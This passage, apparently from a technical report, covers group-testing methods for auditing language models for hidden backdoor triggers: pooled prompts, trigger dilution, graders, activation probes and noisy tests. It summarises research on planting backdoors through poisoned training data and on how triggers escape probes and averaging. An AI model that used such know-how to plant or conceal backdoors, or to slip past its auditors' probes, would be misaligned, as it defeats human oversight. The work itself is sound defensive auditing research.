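A pooled search for more than one trigger assumes that a model can hold several without one weakening another. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested this on three open models with two to three billion parameters. They trained the models to classify texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". They inserted each one into 150 training examples and changed the labels to the one they wanted it to produce. They then inserted each trigger into texts from tasks that the models had not trained on.

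The triggers hardly affected each other. In Llama 3.2-3B, "James Bond" produced the planted label in 89.5% of cases when it was the only trigger in the model, and in 88.2% when the model had all three. Across the three models, no trigger's firing rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. An unplanted phrase, "Tom Jerry", produced the same label about 20% of the time, because the models misclassify some texts even without a trigger.

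However, each test text contained only one trigger phrase. The experiment shows that several triggers can coexist in a model's weights, but an auditor also needs to know what happens when a prompt contains several triggers, or one trigger among many harmless phrases.

More useful for building pools is a further set of tests in which Sivapiromrat and colleagues broke the trigger up. They removed one of its words, or inserted neutral tokens between the two. They ran these tests on a model trained with "James Bond" alone and on models trained with two further triggers as well. In one of those models, the extra triggers were close to "James Bond" in the model's internal representation of words ("Jim Bar" is one of their examples). These are the firing rates for Llama 3.2-3B:

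| Test phrase | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on three similar triggers |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| One token between the words | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| Two tokens between | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| Three tokens between | 45.1% | 87.2% |
| 20 tokens between | 43.7% | 86.4% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8% | 51.8% |

With only one trigger in the model, putting three tokens between the trigger's words reduced the effect to roughly that of a single word. An auditor should therefore keep each candidate whole rather than interleave candidates to save space. The column for similar triggers shows a different risk. If a pool contains "James Watt" on one line and "savings bond" on another, the two halves of the trigger might set off the behaviour together in such a model, even though neither candidate is the trigger. When the auditor splits the pool, the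 halves may separate and the effect may weaken, which would look like a false alarm but would be a good clue.

Reversing "James Bond" also reduced the firing rate sharply, whereas the Gaperon trigger works in almost any order. In *BadEngram* (2026), a trigger still fired about 94% to 95% of the time when shifted left or right, but almost never when its tokens were reversed. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two words from a longer trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor.

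### Making sure the model receives every candidate

A trigger cannot fire if it never reaches the model. Software usually wraps the auditor's text in a template before passing it to the model, and shortens it if it is too long. One common rule deletes the start of the prompt and keeps only the most recent tokens, while another deletes the end. A chat application may keep only the latest messages, or replace older ones with a summary. A summary might preserve the fact that a company is under audit, but it will probably lose an exact string of unusual words.

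Pooling makes truncation more likely because it makes prompts longer. A pool of 1,300 candidates with five tokens each takes up 6,500 tokens. If the application keeps only the last 4,096 tokens, it deletes about 480 candidates. A negative result would then seem to clear all 1,300, although the model received only about 820.

An auditor who runs the model directly can prevent this by recording the final sequence of tokens and checking that it contains every candidate. The same check shows how each candidate was split into tokens. The split can change depending on whether a space, a quotation mark or a line break comes before the phrase, and a backdoor may respond to only one version. An auditor with black-box access can't see the final tokens, but can put a unique harmless code at each end of a prompt of the same length and ask the model to repeat both. If one is missing from the reply, the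 application is shortening the prompt. A third code in the middle helps because some software cuts text there.

### Judging the response to a pool

When an auditor tests one candidate trigger, the trigger may suggest what to look for. A pool of 20 unrelated candidates gives no such hint, so the grader has to watch for any hidden behaviour.

Bouger and colleagues' eight backdoors show how varied the checks would have to be. The backdoors switch the output to French or German, make it cheerful or gloomy, put it in capitals or lower case, or produce the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Bouger and colleagues measured firing rates with a language-identification program, a sentiment classifier, a check of letter case and a search for the exact sentences. Someone who didn't know the eight behaviours in advance would quickly notice a page of capitals, but might not see a gloomy paragraph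 as unusual.

Running many specific checks on each response increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses, together they flag 18%. A more general method is to compare the response with responses to *control pools*, which have the same layout, length and request but contain only strings the auditor trusts. The grader then looks for anything outside the normal range, such as a change of language, an unexpected refusal, a different format or an off-topic sentence. Control pools are necessary because a prompt full of odd phrases can lead to odd responses even in a model with no backdoors.

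The pool's contents can also change a model's behaviour without any hidden trigger. A model may answer in German because several candidates are in German. Testing only those candidates doesn't rule this out, since an ordinary model might still answer in German. A better check is to send the same prompt to a similar model with a different training history. If only the suspect model switches to German, the German text alone probably doesn't explain the change.

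Giving a language-model grader many responses at once saves money, but its verdict on each response can then depend on which others are in the batch. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked five open models with four to nine billion parameters to judge 2,000 items on each of several tasks, in batches of 25. On two of the tasks, spotting harmful comments and marking short answers, redistributing the items among new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Trivial edits to the prompt, such as rewording the instruction, changed far fewer. On an easier task, judging star ratings from reviews, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9%. Grading each pooled response in its own prompt avoids the problem, and Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items.

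### Dilution and the assumption behind the theory

Group testing theory calculates how many tests are needed by assuming that ordinary candidates don't affect the result, however many of them share a pool. A pooled prompt may violate this assumption. Let *p*(*m*, *ℓ*) be the probability that a pool of *m* candidates tests positive when *ℓ* of them are true triggers. Aldridge and colleagues say that *only defects matter* in a test if this probability depends on *ℓ* but not on *m*. The OR rule is the simplest example.

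The theory of noisy tests mostly keeps this assumption, even in the model called "dilution noise", where each true trigger independently fails with a fixed probability *ϑ*. A pool with *ℓ* triggers then tests positive with probability 1 − *ϑ*^*ℓ*. If *ϑ* = 0.1, one trigger gives a positive result 90% of the time and two triggers do so 99% of the time, whether the pool has five members or 5,000. But in a prompt, the firing rate may depend on the size of the pool. Let *f*(*m*) = *p*(*m*, 1) be the rate for a single trigger in a pool of *m*.

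Pooling can miss triggers under a *threshold* model, which in its simplest form says that a pool tests positive only if true triggers make up at least a certain share of it. Suppose the share is one in 20, and the list has five true triggers among 10,000 candidates. An auditor who starts by pooling the whole list gets a negative result and concludes, after one query, that there are no triggers. Random pools of 1,667 all test negative too, so COMP clears the five true triggers along with everything else. Dorfman's pools of 45 also test negative unless at least three of the triggers share one, but pools of 20 would find all five.

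More tests don't necessarily fix this. Aldridge and colleagues rely on the only-defects-matter assumption for their general limits on noisy testing. They cite examples by Teddy Furon in which the assumption doesn't hold and the number of tests needed eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the counting bound as the list grows.

Dilution in a real model is probably more gradual than a sharp threshold. For a first pass over a list of rare triggers, the expected number of triggers that one query detects is about

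(*k*/*n*) · *m* · *f*(*m*).

The best pool size by this measure maximizes *m* · *f*(*m*). If doubling the pool halves the firing rate, the larger pool detects no more triggers per query. But if a trigger fires 90% of the time in pools of 20 and 30% of the time in pools of 100, *m* · *f*(*m*) rises from 18 to 30, so the larger pools detect more triggers per query. Their negative results are much weaker evidence, though. A negative result from a pool of 20 cuts the chance that a given member is a true trigger to about a tenth of what it was, while one from a pool of 100 cuts it only to about 70%. An auditor who wants to find just one trigger might therefore prefer the larger pools, but would need to repeat them many times to rule out every candidate.

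Dilution hides triggers mostly in this first pass, when the pools are largest. Once a pool tests positive, each split makes the pools smaller, so the trigger should fire more reliably with each round.

### How much other text affects a model's response

Studies of prompts with several tasks suggest how *f*(*m*) might behave. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone, and put three to 20 of them into one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy with ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and smaller open models lost more. Although the prompts were well within the permitted length, the models reasoned less about each question. In the median case, a question in a prompt of ten got about 29% of the reasoning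 it got alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, while factual questions with one-word answers showed no such loss.

This suggests that dilution may depend on the type of trigger, though nobody has tested this. A fixed phrase that the model has learned to associate with French output may need no more reasoning than a one-word factual question. A trigger such as "the prompt contains evidence of an audit" may require the model to combine several clues, and could be easier to dilute.

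Batch size also affected accuracy in other studies. According to *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), accuracy stayed nearly level with fewer than 16 items per prompt on a news classification task and fewer than eight on school mathematics problems, then fell steeply as the batches grew. But *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that putting 15 questions in a prompt improved accuracy and cut the tokens used per question from about 3,800 to 840, because the models had been overthinking easy questions.

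Xie and Alanwar found that batching changed many individual verdicts but barely changed the overall agreement with human labels, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. An average firing rate could likewise look acceptable while particular triggers fail in particular pools. Most of the variation came from the order of the items and the position of the item being judged, so reshuffling a pool should help. But when Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch, 52% to 60% of the changed decisions remained. It is better to give each candidate new neighbours as well as a new position, and random fixed designs do this automatically.

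In all of these studies the model had to answer or judge every item, but in a pooled trigger test it answers one request, and a true trigger only has to affect that response. Dilution of triggers could therefore be milder or more severe than the dilution measured in these studies.

### What a limit on pool size does to the number of tests

With five triggers among 10,000 candidates, a random pool of about 1,300 has the ideal 50% chance of testing positive. At ten tokens per candidate, that pool takes up about 13,000 tokens, and many current models accept much longer prompts. Dilution is therefore more likely than prompt length to limit the pool size, unless the candidates are long texts such as system logs.

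Suppose the auditor decides that pools may contain at most *m* candidates. Each candidate must appear in at least one pool, so a complete search takes at least *n*/*m* tests. An adaptive search can come close to this. The auditor divides the list into pools of *m*, tests them all, and uses binary splitting on the positive ones. Aldridge and colleagues give the total as about

*n*/*m* + *k* log₂ *m*,

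plus a small multiple of *k*. With *m* = 20, the first pass takes 500 tests. Finding a trigger in a positive pool then takes at most five more, and one further test checks whether the unresolved members of that pool include another. For five triggers the maximum is 500 + 5 × 6 = 530 tests. The same calculation for other limits, still under the OR rule, gives:

| Largest pool allowed | First pass | Maximum total for *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 5 |
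|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,020 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 500 | 530 |
| 50 | 200 | 235 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 200 | 50 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 65 |

With a limit of 20, almost all the tests go into the first pass. A pool of that size tests positive only about 1% of the time and yields about 0.08 bits, 13 times as much as a test of one candidate. Clever splitting then makes little difference, since Dorfman's scheme would need at most 600 tests instead of 530. The number of triggers also matters less than before, with the maximum rising from 506 tests for one trigger to 620 for 20.

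Raising the limit on candidates per pool therefore helps more than improving the search method, at least up to a few hundred candidates. Raising it from 20 to 100 saves 390 tests, but raising it from 200 to 1,000 saves only 30, so an auditor could use pools well below the theoretical ideal size and need few extra tests.

A limit on pool size is a bigger problem for fixed designs than for adaptive ones, because fixed designs cannot concentrate later tests on the positive pools. If the auditor randomly divides the list into pools of 20 twice, the total is 1,000 tests, and COMP reports on average about 0.9 ordinary candidates along with the five triggers. A third division brings the total to 1,500 tests and reduces the chance of any such error to below 1%. Dorfman's two-round scheme needs at most 600 tests here, far fewer than either one-round design.

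Laboratories sometimes also have to limit how many pools one person can be in because a blood sample runs out after a few tests, but auditors can put a phrase into any number of prompts.

### Pooling images, and the missing experiment with text

In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) pooled the inputs of an image classifier, adapting it so that one forward pass could check several pictures. They wanted to find rare pictures of firearms, as a website's moderators might. Their test set had about 50,000 images, of which 0.1% showed firearms.

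The first method averaged the pixels of the images in each pool. It found 92% of the firearm pictures with two images per pool but only 64% with four. When the network instead processed each image separately through its first layers and then merged the resulting features, it found every firearm picture, even in pools of 16. The best version merged images in stages, first in pairs and then in larger groups, and retested positive pools in progressively smaller groups. It reduced total computation by over 73%. The false positive rate also fell, from 0.18% to 0.02%, because an image had to test positive several times before the system flagged it.

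The pixel results clearly show dilution, since each of four images contributes only a quarter of the mixture. They don't predict how often a trigger will fire in a prompt, where its tokens remain intact. The success of the merged features doesn't directly apply to prompts either. Liang and Zou knew what they were looking for and used labelled examples of it to train the network on whole groups, so it learned to respond to a single firearm picture among 15 others. An auditor has no examples of the unknown trigger, and retraining the suspect model could change the behaviour under investigation. Liang and Zou left applying their method to text for future work.

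An experiment with text would be fairly simple. A researcher could take a Gaperon model, whose French trigger is public, and mix the trigger with 4, 19, 99 and 499 harmless phrases. Running 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it for each pool size, or 1,600 queries in total, would let the researcher estimate the firing rate and the false-alarm rate to within about seven percentage points at 95% confidence. Since Gaperon's trigger normally comes at the end of a text, the researcher would need to test it both there and earlier in the pool to separate the effect of position from the effect of the other phrases.

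An auditor with access to the weights could make a similar measurement by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the suspect model. Bouger and colleagues planted theirs in only 50 training steps. The measured *f*(*m*) would help the auditor choose a pool size, but the unknown trigger might be more or less sensitive to crowding than the planted one, just as "James Bond", with its words separated, fired far more often in one model than in another.

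## Pooling readings of a model's activations

An auditor with white-box access can score a pooled prompt from the model's activations instead of its response. This saves the cost of writing a response and the trouble of grading it, provided that a true trigger leaves a trace that an activation probe can detect. Activations also offer more ways to combine measurements, and researchers use the word "pooling" for several of them:

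- **Pooling candidates** puts several candidates through the model in one forward pass.
- **Merging probes** combines the scores of several probes into one number.
- **Combining tokens** turns one probe's scores at all the tokens of a prompt into a single score.

Only pooling candidates reduces the number of forward passes. Merging probes mainly reduces the work of preparing them. Combining tokens saves nothing by itself, and combining them poorly can hide a trigger in a long pool.

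### Several candidates in one forward pass

Suppose each candidate is 10 tokens long and the request that follows is 30. Testing 20 candidates separately takes 20 passes of 40 tokens each, or 800 tokens. A single prompt containing all 20 candidates and the request has 230 tokens. Pooling therefore cuts the number of passes by 95% but the number of tokens processed by only 71%.

A response gives one result for the whole pool, whereas a probe gives a score at every token. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the score jumps at the end of the seventh candidate, the auditor can test that candidate alone next and may not need to split the pool. Reading the activations only at the last token of the prompt is riskier, because they may not show a trigger that appeared early in the prompt.

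When Liang and Zou merged images inside a classifier, they ran the first fifth of the layers on each image separately and the rest once per pool. If all layers need the same amount of computation, a pool of 16 uses 0.2 + 0.8/16, or 25%, of the computation per image that individual testing does. No pool size can reduce that below 20%. Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, calculated each image's early features once and reused them in every pool that contained the image. Each image could then belong to many pools with little extra computation, which made the final answer less sensitive to a wrong result in any one pool.

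A suspect language model has not been trained on merged inputs, so if an auditor averaged the internal states of 16 prompts inside it, a negative result would be only weak evidence that none of the prompts triggers the hidden behaviour.

### What trace a trigger leaves

The Gaperon models provide the most detailed evidence on whether a probe can detect a trigger. Kulumba and colleagues trained a separate language probe for each layer, using 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classified triggered text as English until the last layer. They recognised ordinary French at every layer, so poor training does not explain why they missed the trigger.

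The researchers also found that between layers 3 and 7, many attention heads (components that move information between tokens) combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last token of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The combined signal stays at that last token until the final layer, where one component accounts for about 62% of the switch to French. From layer 28 onwards, disrupting the other eight trigger tokens made little difference.

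Kulumba and colleagues, who studied one trigger in one model, suggest that the hidden signal lies at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. They also found that the French-English direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so this geometric explanation is less certain than the observation that the probes failed.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* seems at first to suggest the opposite. It compares the attention heads that matter most when a trigger switches the language with those that matter most when the text is already in that language. To isolate the trigger's effect, the researchers replaced the real trigger in 1,000 English passages with fake Latin phrases of the same length. Across three model sizes and two languages, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both cases, far more than chance would produce.

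The two findings are compatible, because the signal could travel through most of the network in a form that language probes miss and then join the ordinary circuits for French near the end. In the middle-sized model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the heads that stand out in both lists for French are in layers 27 and 30. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* concludes that methods that look for abnormal activations may miss this kind of trigger, and that monitoring heads with a known function might work better.

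If a probe for the behaviour works only at the last layer, it has little advantage over the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Kulumba and colleagues compared the scores of typical French and English tokens at the end of each prompt. The French tokens scored higher in 98% of prompts with the trigger and in 12% of prompts with the trigger's nine tokens scrambled. Like a probe, this comparison takes a single forward pass, but it needs only two short lists of tokens and no training. It is the better choice for a behaviour that shows in the first word of the response.

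Activations could still help with behaviours that appear only later in a response, such as a security flaw in a long program, but neither Gaperon study tested such a behaviour. A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might detect the signal in the middle layers, though assembling those prompts requires already knowing the trigger.

### Many probes on one forward pass

A probe normally detects a behaviour, such as switching to French or refusing a request, rather than a candidate. Detecting the candidate would be pointless, since the auditor wrote the prompt. Merging probes therefore pools possible behaviours, which could be useful when an auditor has a list of candidates but doesn't know what they might set off.

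Running the probes takes little compute. In the Gaperon model, a linear probe multiplies each of 4,096 activations by a weight and adds up the results. Ten thousand such probes need about 41 million multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about 8 billion, so the probes add about 0.5%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) doesn't count the compute needed to produce the activations, because the model produces them anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

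Preparing the probes takes more work, since 1,000 behaviours at 30 pairs of sentences each require 60,000 labelled sentences. One probe trained to detect any of the 1,000 behaviours might need fewer examples of each, but it could also learn to detect only the most common ones. Ghosh and colleagues extended their method to off-topic images that belong to no predefined class, which is closer to the situation of an auditor who does not know what the hidden behaviour is.

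Merging the readings also makes it simpler to calibrate the threshold above which a score counts as positive. With 1,000 separate probes, false alarms add up. The auditor can limit them by running all the probes on control prompts, recording the highest score for each prompt, and setting a single threshold that this score rarely exceeds. The control prompts are assumed to be harmless and need no other labels.

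### Adding up the scores of several probes

The simplest way to merge *m* linear probes is to add their scores. The sum is also a linear probe, so the auditor can add the directions beforehand and take one reading instead of *m*.

The price is noise. Suppose a behaviour raises the score of its own probe by *a* and leaves the others unchanged, and each probe's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. If the variations are independent, their variances add up to *m*, so the standard deviation of the sum is √*m*. The signal is still *a*, and the ratio of signal to noise falls to

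*a* / √*m*.

Taking the highest of the *m* scores avoids most of this loss. The threshold has to rise as *m* grows, because more probes can score high by chance, but it rises slowly. The table assumes normally distributed noise, a signal of *a* = 5 and a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Number of probes | Behaviour detected by the sum | Behaviour detected by the highest score |
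|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 57% | 99% |
| 25 | 9% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 60% |

Repeating the measurement cancels out the computation that pooling saves. Averaging over *r* prompts reduces the noise by a factor of √*r*, so a sum of 25 probes needs 25 prompts to be as reliable as one probe on one prompt. The prompts have to differ, since the same prompt gives the same activations each time. The auditor would therefore run 24 extra forward passes to avoid 24 small multiplications.

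Real probes are likely to do worse than this, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair, the noise in a sum of 100 probes is 33 instead of 10. Part of that shared variation might come from the prompt's layout or length, and subtracting the score of a similar control prompt would remove that part.

The directions can also interfere with each other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, positively or negatively. When the auditor adds *m* of them, the response to one behaviour changes from 1 to roughly 1 ± √*m*/64. With 100 probes the change is about 16%, but with 4,096 it is as large as the signal. Probes for opposite behaviours, such as a cheerful and a gloomy tone, may cancel out even when the auditor adds only those two.

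An auditor who already has the probes should therefore read them separately and use the highest score. Adding them makes sense only if the separate scores are unavailable or too large to store.

### Tests that count true triggers

Adding would be much more attractive if each true trigger contributed exactly one unit and there were no noise. The total would then be the number of true triggers in the pool. Mathematicians call this *quantitative group testing*, and it goes back to puzzles about finding counterfeit coins by weighing them. In symbols,

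**y** = *A***x**,

where *A* is the test matrix, **x** has a 1 for each true trigger and a 0 for every other candidate, and **y** lists the counts.

In the earlier example with eight candidates, of which 3 and 6 are triggers, the search under the OR rule took eight tests. With counts it takes six:

1. The whole list gives 2.
2. {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 1, so {5, 6, 7, 8} must also contain one trigger.
3. {1, 2} gives 0, so the first trigger is 3 or 4.
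4. {3} gives 1, which also clears 4.
5. {5, 6} gives 1, which clears 7 and 8.
6. {5} gives 0, so the second trigger is 6.

The auditor can subtract instead of running more tests to check what is left. More generally, a count can take *k* + 1 values, so *T* tests can distinguish up to (*k* + 1)^*T* sets of triggers instead of 2^*T*. With 10,000 candidates, the counting bound drops from 60 tests to 24 for five triggers, and from 804 to 121 for 100 triggers.

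Fixed designs cannot get that close to the bound. Aldridge and colleagues explain that the counts in a fixed design mostly fall within about √*k* of their average, so each one carries only about half as much information as the range of values suggests. On long lists with *k* well below *n*, the best fixed design needs about

2*k* log(*n*/*k*) / log *k*

tests, twice the number given by the counting argument.

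These savings require every true trigger to add the same amount, ordinary candidates to add nothing, and two triggers to add twice as much as one. If one trigger already switches the response to French in 99% of cases, a second French trigger can add almost nothing. The noise must also be small compared with the effect of a single trigger. Suppose the auditor takes one score from the end of each candidate and adds the scores together, and a trigger again raises its score by five standard deviations. Rounding the sum to the nearest whole number of triggers gives the wrong count about 1% of the time for one candidate, 21% for four and 62% for 25. The auditor already has the separate scores in this case, so adding them only loses information.

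Counting is more useful when the network does the adding before anyone can take a reading. Ghosh and colleagues trained their image network to count objectionable images. For a pool of *r* images, it has *r* + 1 outputs, one for each number of objectionable images from 0 to *r*. The count gave better results than a yes-or-no output when objectionable images were relatively common. This fits the theory, since a count adds little to a yes-or-no answer when a pool rarely contains two positives.

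A search can still succeed when a few counts are wrong. Grampurohit, Mulleti and Rajwade (2025), in *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing*, trained a neural network to decode counts from simulated searches with 100 items, six of them defective on average. In one set of experiments with 35 tests and about 7% of the counts off by one, their decoder did about as well as a standard method that knew the exact number of defective items. But they also cite theoretical work showing that even mild noise can make reliable recovery much harder, and Aldridge and colleagues note that noise generally makes the required number of tests grow faster when the answer must be exact.

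### Tests decided by the strongest signal

Using the highest score leads to a different branch of the theory, *tropical group testing*. *Tropical Group Testing* (2022) developed it for PCR, the laboratory method used to detect Covid-19. A PCR machine copies the virus's genetic material in cycles until there is enough to detect. In a mixed sample, the number of cycles needed depends largely on the person with the most virus. It therefore indicates how much virus that person has, but not how many people are positive.

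*Small error algorithms for tropical group testing* (2023) adapts COMP and DD to such results. Tropical COMP gives each candidate the weakest level found in any of its tests. In the earlier table of seven candidates and five tests, suppose candidate 2 is a strong trigger and candidate 4 is a weak one. Tests B and D are strongly positive, test E is weakly positive, and tests A and C are negative. Candidate 4 appears in test E, so it cannot be strong, and the strong result of test B must come from candidate 2 or 7. Under the OR rule, candidate 4 could also have explained the result of test B.

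Tropical COMP needs about as many tests as ordinary COMP, e · *k* · ln *n*, but tropical DD can need far fewer. The levels also lower the counting bound. If two of the five triggers among 10,000 candidates are strong and three are weak, the bound falls from 60 tests to 40, even though the auditor also has to find out which triggers are strong. In an adaptive search, the auditor can use binary splitting to find the strongest trigger, remove it and look for the next.

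For this to work on activations, one strong trigger must outweigh several weak ones, and even the weakest must stand out from ordinary candidates. In PCR, the amounts of virus often differ by many orders of magnitude, so the strongest sample dominates. Nobody has shown that triggers differ in this way. Noise also limits how weak a detectable trigger can be. If ordinary candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages about 2.5 among 100 candidates and about 3.9 among 10,000. A trigger that raises its score by 3 would often stand out in the smaller pool but usually be missed in the larger one.

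### Combining one probe's scores across tokens

A probe produces one score for each token in a prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to reduce these to one score: using only the last token, averaging over all tokens, and *attention pooling*, a weighted average whose weights the probe learns. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also tries the highest token score and the highest average over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens.

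The choice matters most for long prompts. Suppose a trigger raises the scores of *s* tokens out of *N* by *a*, and the noise at each token is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The average rises by *as*/*N*, while its noise is 1/√*N*, so the ratio of signal to noise is

*as* / √*N*.

With *a* = 5 and *s* = 10, this ratio is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.44 in a pool of 13,000 tokens. Averaging over a ten-token window that covers the trigger gives a ratio of about 16 at any prompt length. If the trace occupies a single token, as in the late layers of the Gaperon model, that window reduces the ratio from 5 to 1.6, so the highest single token is the better choice.

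Kramár and colleagues measured the effect on real prompts. They trained probes, almost all on short prompts only, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts made from code repositories, and on harmless long prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
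|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token for each learned direction | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| The same with 20 directions | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging the token scores missed nearly every attack. Taking the highest score caught nearly all of them but sometimes flagged harmless prompts. One likely reason is that the thresholds were set on short prompts, and a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has far more chances to produce one high score. The sliding window rarely missed attacks or flagged harmless prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

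Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, found a smaller advantage for maxima on much shorter texts. They trained detectors to tell false answers from correct ones, using activations from three language models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random false answer above a random correct one. Taking maxima beat averaging in all 12 combinations of model and short-answer test, by about two percentage points on average, and in all six long-answer tests.

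For Mistral-Nemo, the advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. For the smallest model, it stayed at about one point. The longer answers also came from different prompts and included a different share of false answers, so length may not be the only cause.

Taking the maximum helped only after the detector had turned each token's activations into learned features. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each raw activation instead, the result was worse than averaging in nine of the 12 short-answer combinations. An auditor should therefore calculate probe scores first and then take their maximum.

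The results favour scoring pooled prompts by a short sliding window or the highest-scoring token, with a threshold set on control pools of the same length. A reading with a few per cent of errors can still save money as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash only for prompts on which a probe's result was uncertain. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In a trigger search, the auditor could likewise generate and grade responses only for pools with borderline scores. However, all these probes relied on labelled examples of their targets, which an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour does not have.

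### Averaging over a whole list of candidates

A backdoor signal can also disappear when the auditor tests every candidate separately and averages the results. In *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to detect whether a model had a backdoor. They took 62,599 phrases from Google Books and inserted each one at two positions in eight ordinary texts. They recorded the model's output scores and trained a classifier on summaries of these scores. They used 420 models from the TrojAI programme, about half with backdoors, and kept half of the models for testing.

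The list did not contain the exact triggers, but fragments were often enough. In backdoored models that sorted texts into categories, a partial trigger cut accuracy on the targeted texts from 97% to 20%, and the full trigger cut it to 2%. The researchers showed the difference between clean and backdoored models in the lowest 0.01% of the scores, because it would barely change an average over the whole list.

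The classifier's AUC was 0.59 when it received averages, little better than guessing, 0.61 with maxima and 0.56 with minima. It rose to 0.94 with a summary that recorded the shape of the whole distribution, with extra detail at both ends. The result for minima is surprising because the lowest scores carried the signal. Lyu and colleagues think that all three simple summaries smooth out the important values. Another possible reason is that a clean model also produces unusual scores for a few phrases, so a single extreme score is weak evidence of a hidden trigger.

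The method does not reduce the number of forward passes, which is about a million for each model. The result indicates whether the model has a hidden trigger, but not what the trigger is. An auditor who keeps the separate scores can also use them to rank the phrases and shorten the list for a later search.

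## Triggers that fire only sometimes and graders that err

Even testing a candidate alone can give the wrong result. A true trigger may fail to fire, an ordinary response may resemble the hidden behaviour, and the grader may misjudge a response. Unlike dilution, these errors can be equally likely in pools of any size. Group testing has well-developed methods for handling them, but they require more tests. With five triggers among 10,000 candidates, a 10% error rate nearly doubles the minimum number of tests, from 60 to about 112, and the simplest methods need several times more than that.

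### Where the errors come from

A language model normally picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that this randomness, measured with the model and prompt held fixed, accounted for about 11% of the variation in output quality and 34% of the variation in output quantity.

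Planted triggers usually fire when they are present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a working backdoor as one with a firing rate near 1. The backdoors in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which make AI agents pass private data to an attacker, fired in over 94% of queries containing the trigger. When the trigger was one word, they also fired by mistake in about 1% of ordinary queries, compared with 0.1% when it was four or five words.

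Triggers that are situations rather than phrases may fire less reliably. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. A candidate on the auditor's list might only partly meet that condition.

Graders often err more in one direction than the other. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares a language-model grader with human labels on 500 responses. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses (14%) as unsafe, but missed three of the 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then discussed the subject harmlessly.

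Firing and grading errors combine. Let *f* be the firing rate, *s* the share of real hidden behaviours that the grader flags, and *a* the share of ordinary responses that it flags by mistake. A pool with one true trigger then tests positive with probability

*fs* + (1 − *f*)*a*.

With *f* = 0.9 and the error rates from *SARSteer*, a pool containing a trigger tests positive 90% of the time, and a pool without one tests positive 14% of the time. If the auditor divides 10,000 candidates into 500 pools of 20, about 1% of the pools contain one of the five triggers. About 72 pools would test positive, but only four or five of those would contain a trigger.

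*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains how such errors distort an overall rate. If a share *p* of all responses is flagged, the corrected estimate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) amounts to (*p* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). This estimates how often the hidden behaviour occurred, but doesn't identify the pools where it occurred. The estimate would also be poor here, because the triggers raise the share of positive pools by only 0.8 percentage points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.6 points.

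### Models of a noisy test

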